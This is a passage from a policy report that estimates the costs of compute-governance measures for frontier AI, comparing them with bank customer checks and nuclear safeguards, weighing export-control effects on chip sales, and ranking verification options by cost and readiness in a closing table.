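Adapting the performance counters already in H100s would be cheaper, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against an adversary. A guarantee processor would be harder to defeat, but Ansari found no published work on how much it would slow the chip. Even a 5% slowdown would add about $49 million to the cost of a run the size of Grok 4's, and it would affect honest work too.

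### Government staff

Reports are useful only if officials have time to read them. For the January 2024 rule, Commerce assumed that it would receive 500 notifications a year and that two officials would each spend ten hours on every one, at $102.30 an hour. It gave the total as $409,200, but 10,000 hours at that rate comes to $1,023,000. Even the higher figure is small, equivalent to about five full-time jobs.

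Finding companies that don't report takes many more people. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to cover export controls on every kind of product. That is close to the price of one training run at the 10²⁶ threshold. The bureau had somewhat more than 500 employees, and only one export control officer posted abroad to cover Southeast Asia, a main smuggling route for AI chips.

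The November 2026 rule gives the same bureau more licences to review and more data centres to watch. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule doesn't show how much smuggling new licences would stop compared with better enforcement of the old ones. Licensing mostly affects companies that apply, so spending the same money on extra investigators might well stop more smuggling.

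#### The comparison with banks

The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared the identity checks in the January 2024 proposal to those that banks have long carried out. Banking shows that private companies can screen customers for a government on a very large scale, and that they will absorb the cost or pass it on.

The comparison with banks is misleading in some respects. A bank knows exactly how much money a customer deposits, while a cloud provider can only estimate how much computation a customer performs. Banks also have millions of customers who could be laundering money, but only a few companies can afford a frontier training run. Checking compute customers could therefore cost much less than checking bank customers, if the checks covered only large compute customers. However, many leading developers own their chips, so they have no outside provider to check them.

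In November 2026 the Treasury's financial-crimes office proposed that banks stop verifying the owners behind every new business account by default and concentrate on risky ones, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). A compute-monitoring scheme with a high minimum size would be similarly selective from the start.

#### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

In the early 2020s the International Atomic Energy Agency spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, its checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It had about 280 inspectors, so safeguards cost about €540,000 per inspector, including laboratories, cameras and analysts. At the same rate, the 232 inspectors in Shavit's worldwide estimate would cost about €125 million a year, and the 470 needed for today's stock of chips about €250 million. Governments together could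 easily afford this, since a single training run the size of Grok 4's costs several times as much.

Some of the administrative systems exist too. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department already has forms for reporting nuclear-related activities to an international agency. Ansari also borrows the agency's security standard, arguing that monitoring hardware only needs to make tampering evident, as inspectors' seals do, which should be cheaper than making it impossible.

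But nuclear inspectors mostly weigh, count and sample material, and uranium enriched for a bomb is physically different from reactor fuel, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has not. Inspectors would therefore need transcripts and computing time as well as access to buildings, and the €250 million doesn't include the transcripts or the computing time. The agency also does most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers allow inspections only at sites they offer. An AI treaty would achieve little unless inspectors had full access in the United States and China.

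### Lost sales and foreign competitors

Chip companies worry more about losing customers than about paperwork. The Semiconductor Industry Association argues in *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) that overseas markets provide more than 80% of American chip sales, and that this revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. If tracking made foreign buyers choose Huawei, the United States would lose both the sales and its ability to monitor the chips.

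The 80% figure covers every kind of chip, and the association was writing about export controls in general. The figure gives an idea of how much money is at risk, but it isn't evidence that tracking drives buyers away. China's summons to Nvidia over alleged back doors is more direct evidence that calls for tracking can damage trust, but the effect of tracking is hard to separate from the effects of American sales bans and China's support for its own chipmakers. Huawei's limited output makes it hard for many buyers to switch now, though switching will get easier if Huawei expands.

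The remote-access rule puts a large rental business at risk. *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that China could have remote access to computing power equal to about a million H100s by the end of 2026 (range 680,000 to 1.46 million). The institute projects 2.8 million a year later. At $2 an hour each, a million H100s would earn $17.5 billion a year if customers rented them all the time. The actual loss should be much smaller, because BIS can grant licences, some uses are exempt and operators can find other customers.

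Whether rules drive work abroad depends on what they cover. The January 2024 proposal applied to American cloud companies and their resellers, so a foreign customer could have avoided it by renting from a non-American company. The November 2026 rule covers American chips wherever they are. According to Morrison Foerster, they remain covered even when built into foreign-made equipment. An overseas data centre can avoid the rule only by using non-American chips, and the industry fears that data centres will switch to them.

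The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for a licence, while an American competitor in Malaysia may not have to. This strengthens the industry's case, because the companies with the most reason to consider Chinese chips face the extra delay.

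Supporters of monitoring reply that it affects few firms. This argument is convincing for training reports but much less so for chip tracking, which would affect every foreign buyer of an advanced chip.

They also argue that Washington could allow more exports if it could verify where chips went and who used them. The one official precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which replaced a presumption of denial for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review. The conditions include customer identification, tests by an independent laboratory and lists of remote users. But the policy applies only to the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, so the chips' age may have mattered more to the decision than the checks.

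The US government has also loosened controls without better verification. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The licence exemption in the November 2026 rule depends on where a buyer or its parent has its headquarters, so a Malaysian company can't earn it by installing location software. The promise of freer exports would be more credible if the law guaranteed easier licences for verified chips.

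Companies that sell tracking technology make the same argument about exports, and a legal requirement would create customers for them. Nvidia has interests on both sides because it supplies tracking software and wants to sell more chips abroad. The argument could still be right, but one licensing policy is weak evidence for it.

### From cheap and ready to costly and distant

The table ranks the main measures by cost and readiness together. The dates for new chips assume that work starts now and takes five and a half to eight years in all, in line with the estimate Ansari cites.

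| Measure | Main cost | Who pays first | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the billing records that providers already have | Storage | Cloud providers | Now |
| Reports on large training runs | About $52,000 a year per company | Developers | Now, if a law requires them |
| Identity checks on large customers | $8,100 to $44,700 a year per provider, plus the checks | Cloud providers | Soon, though sharing data between providers would take longer |
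| Telemetry and power meters | Equipment and analysts | Operators | Now at cooperative sites |
| Location checks by signal delay | Software, servers and follow-up visits | Chipmakers and governments | Now for ruling out most countries |
| Weight snapshots with worldwide inspections | €125 million to €250 million a year, plus any slowdown | Governments and operators | After new firmware and a treaty |
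| Testing and re-running secret training | 1% to 2% of the computation, plus a trusted cluster | Operators and governments | After more research |
| Metering or guarantee processors in new chips | Redesign and an unknown slowdown | Chipmakers, then their customers | About 2032 to 2034 |

A single government could introduce the first five measures, mostly at companies' expense. The last three would be most useful between rival states, and nobody has an obvious commercial reason to pay for them. A chipmaker that spent years developing a guarantee processor would have a slower product that some buyers distrusted. Governments that want the option of a verified treaty in the 2030s would therefore probably have to fund the research themselves, years before they know whether the other side will sign.
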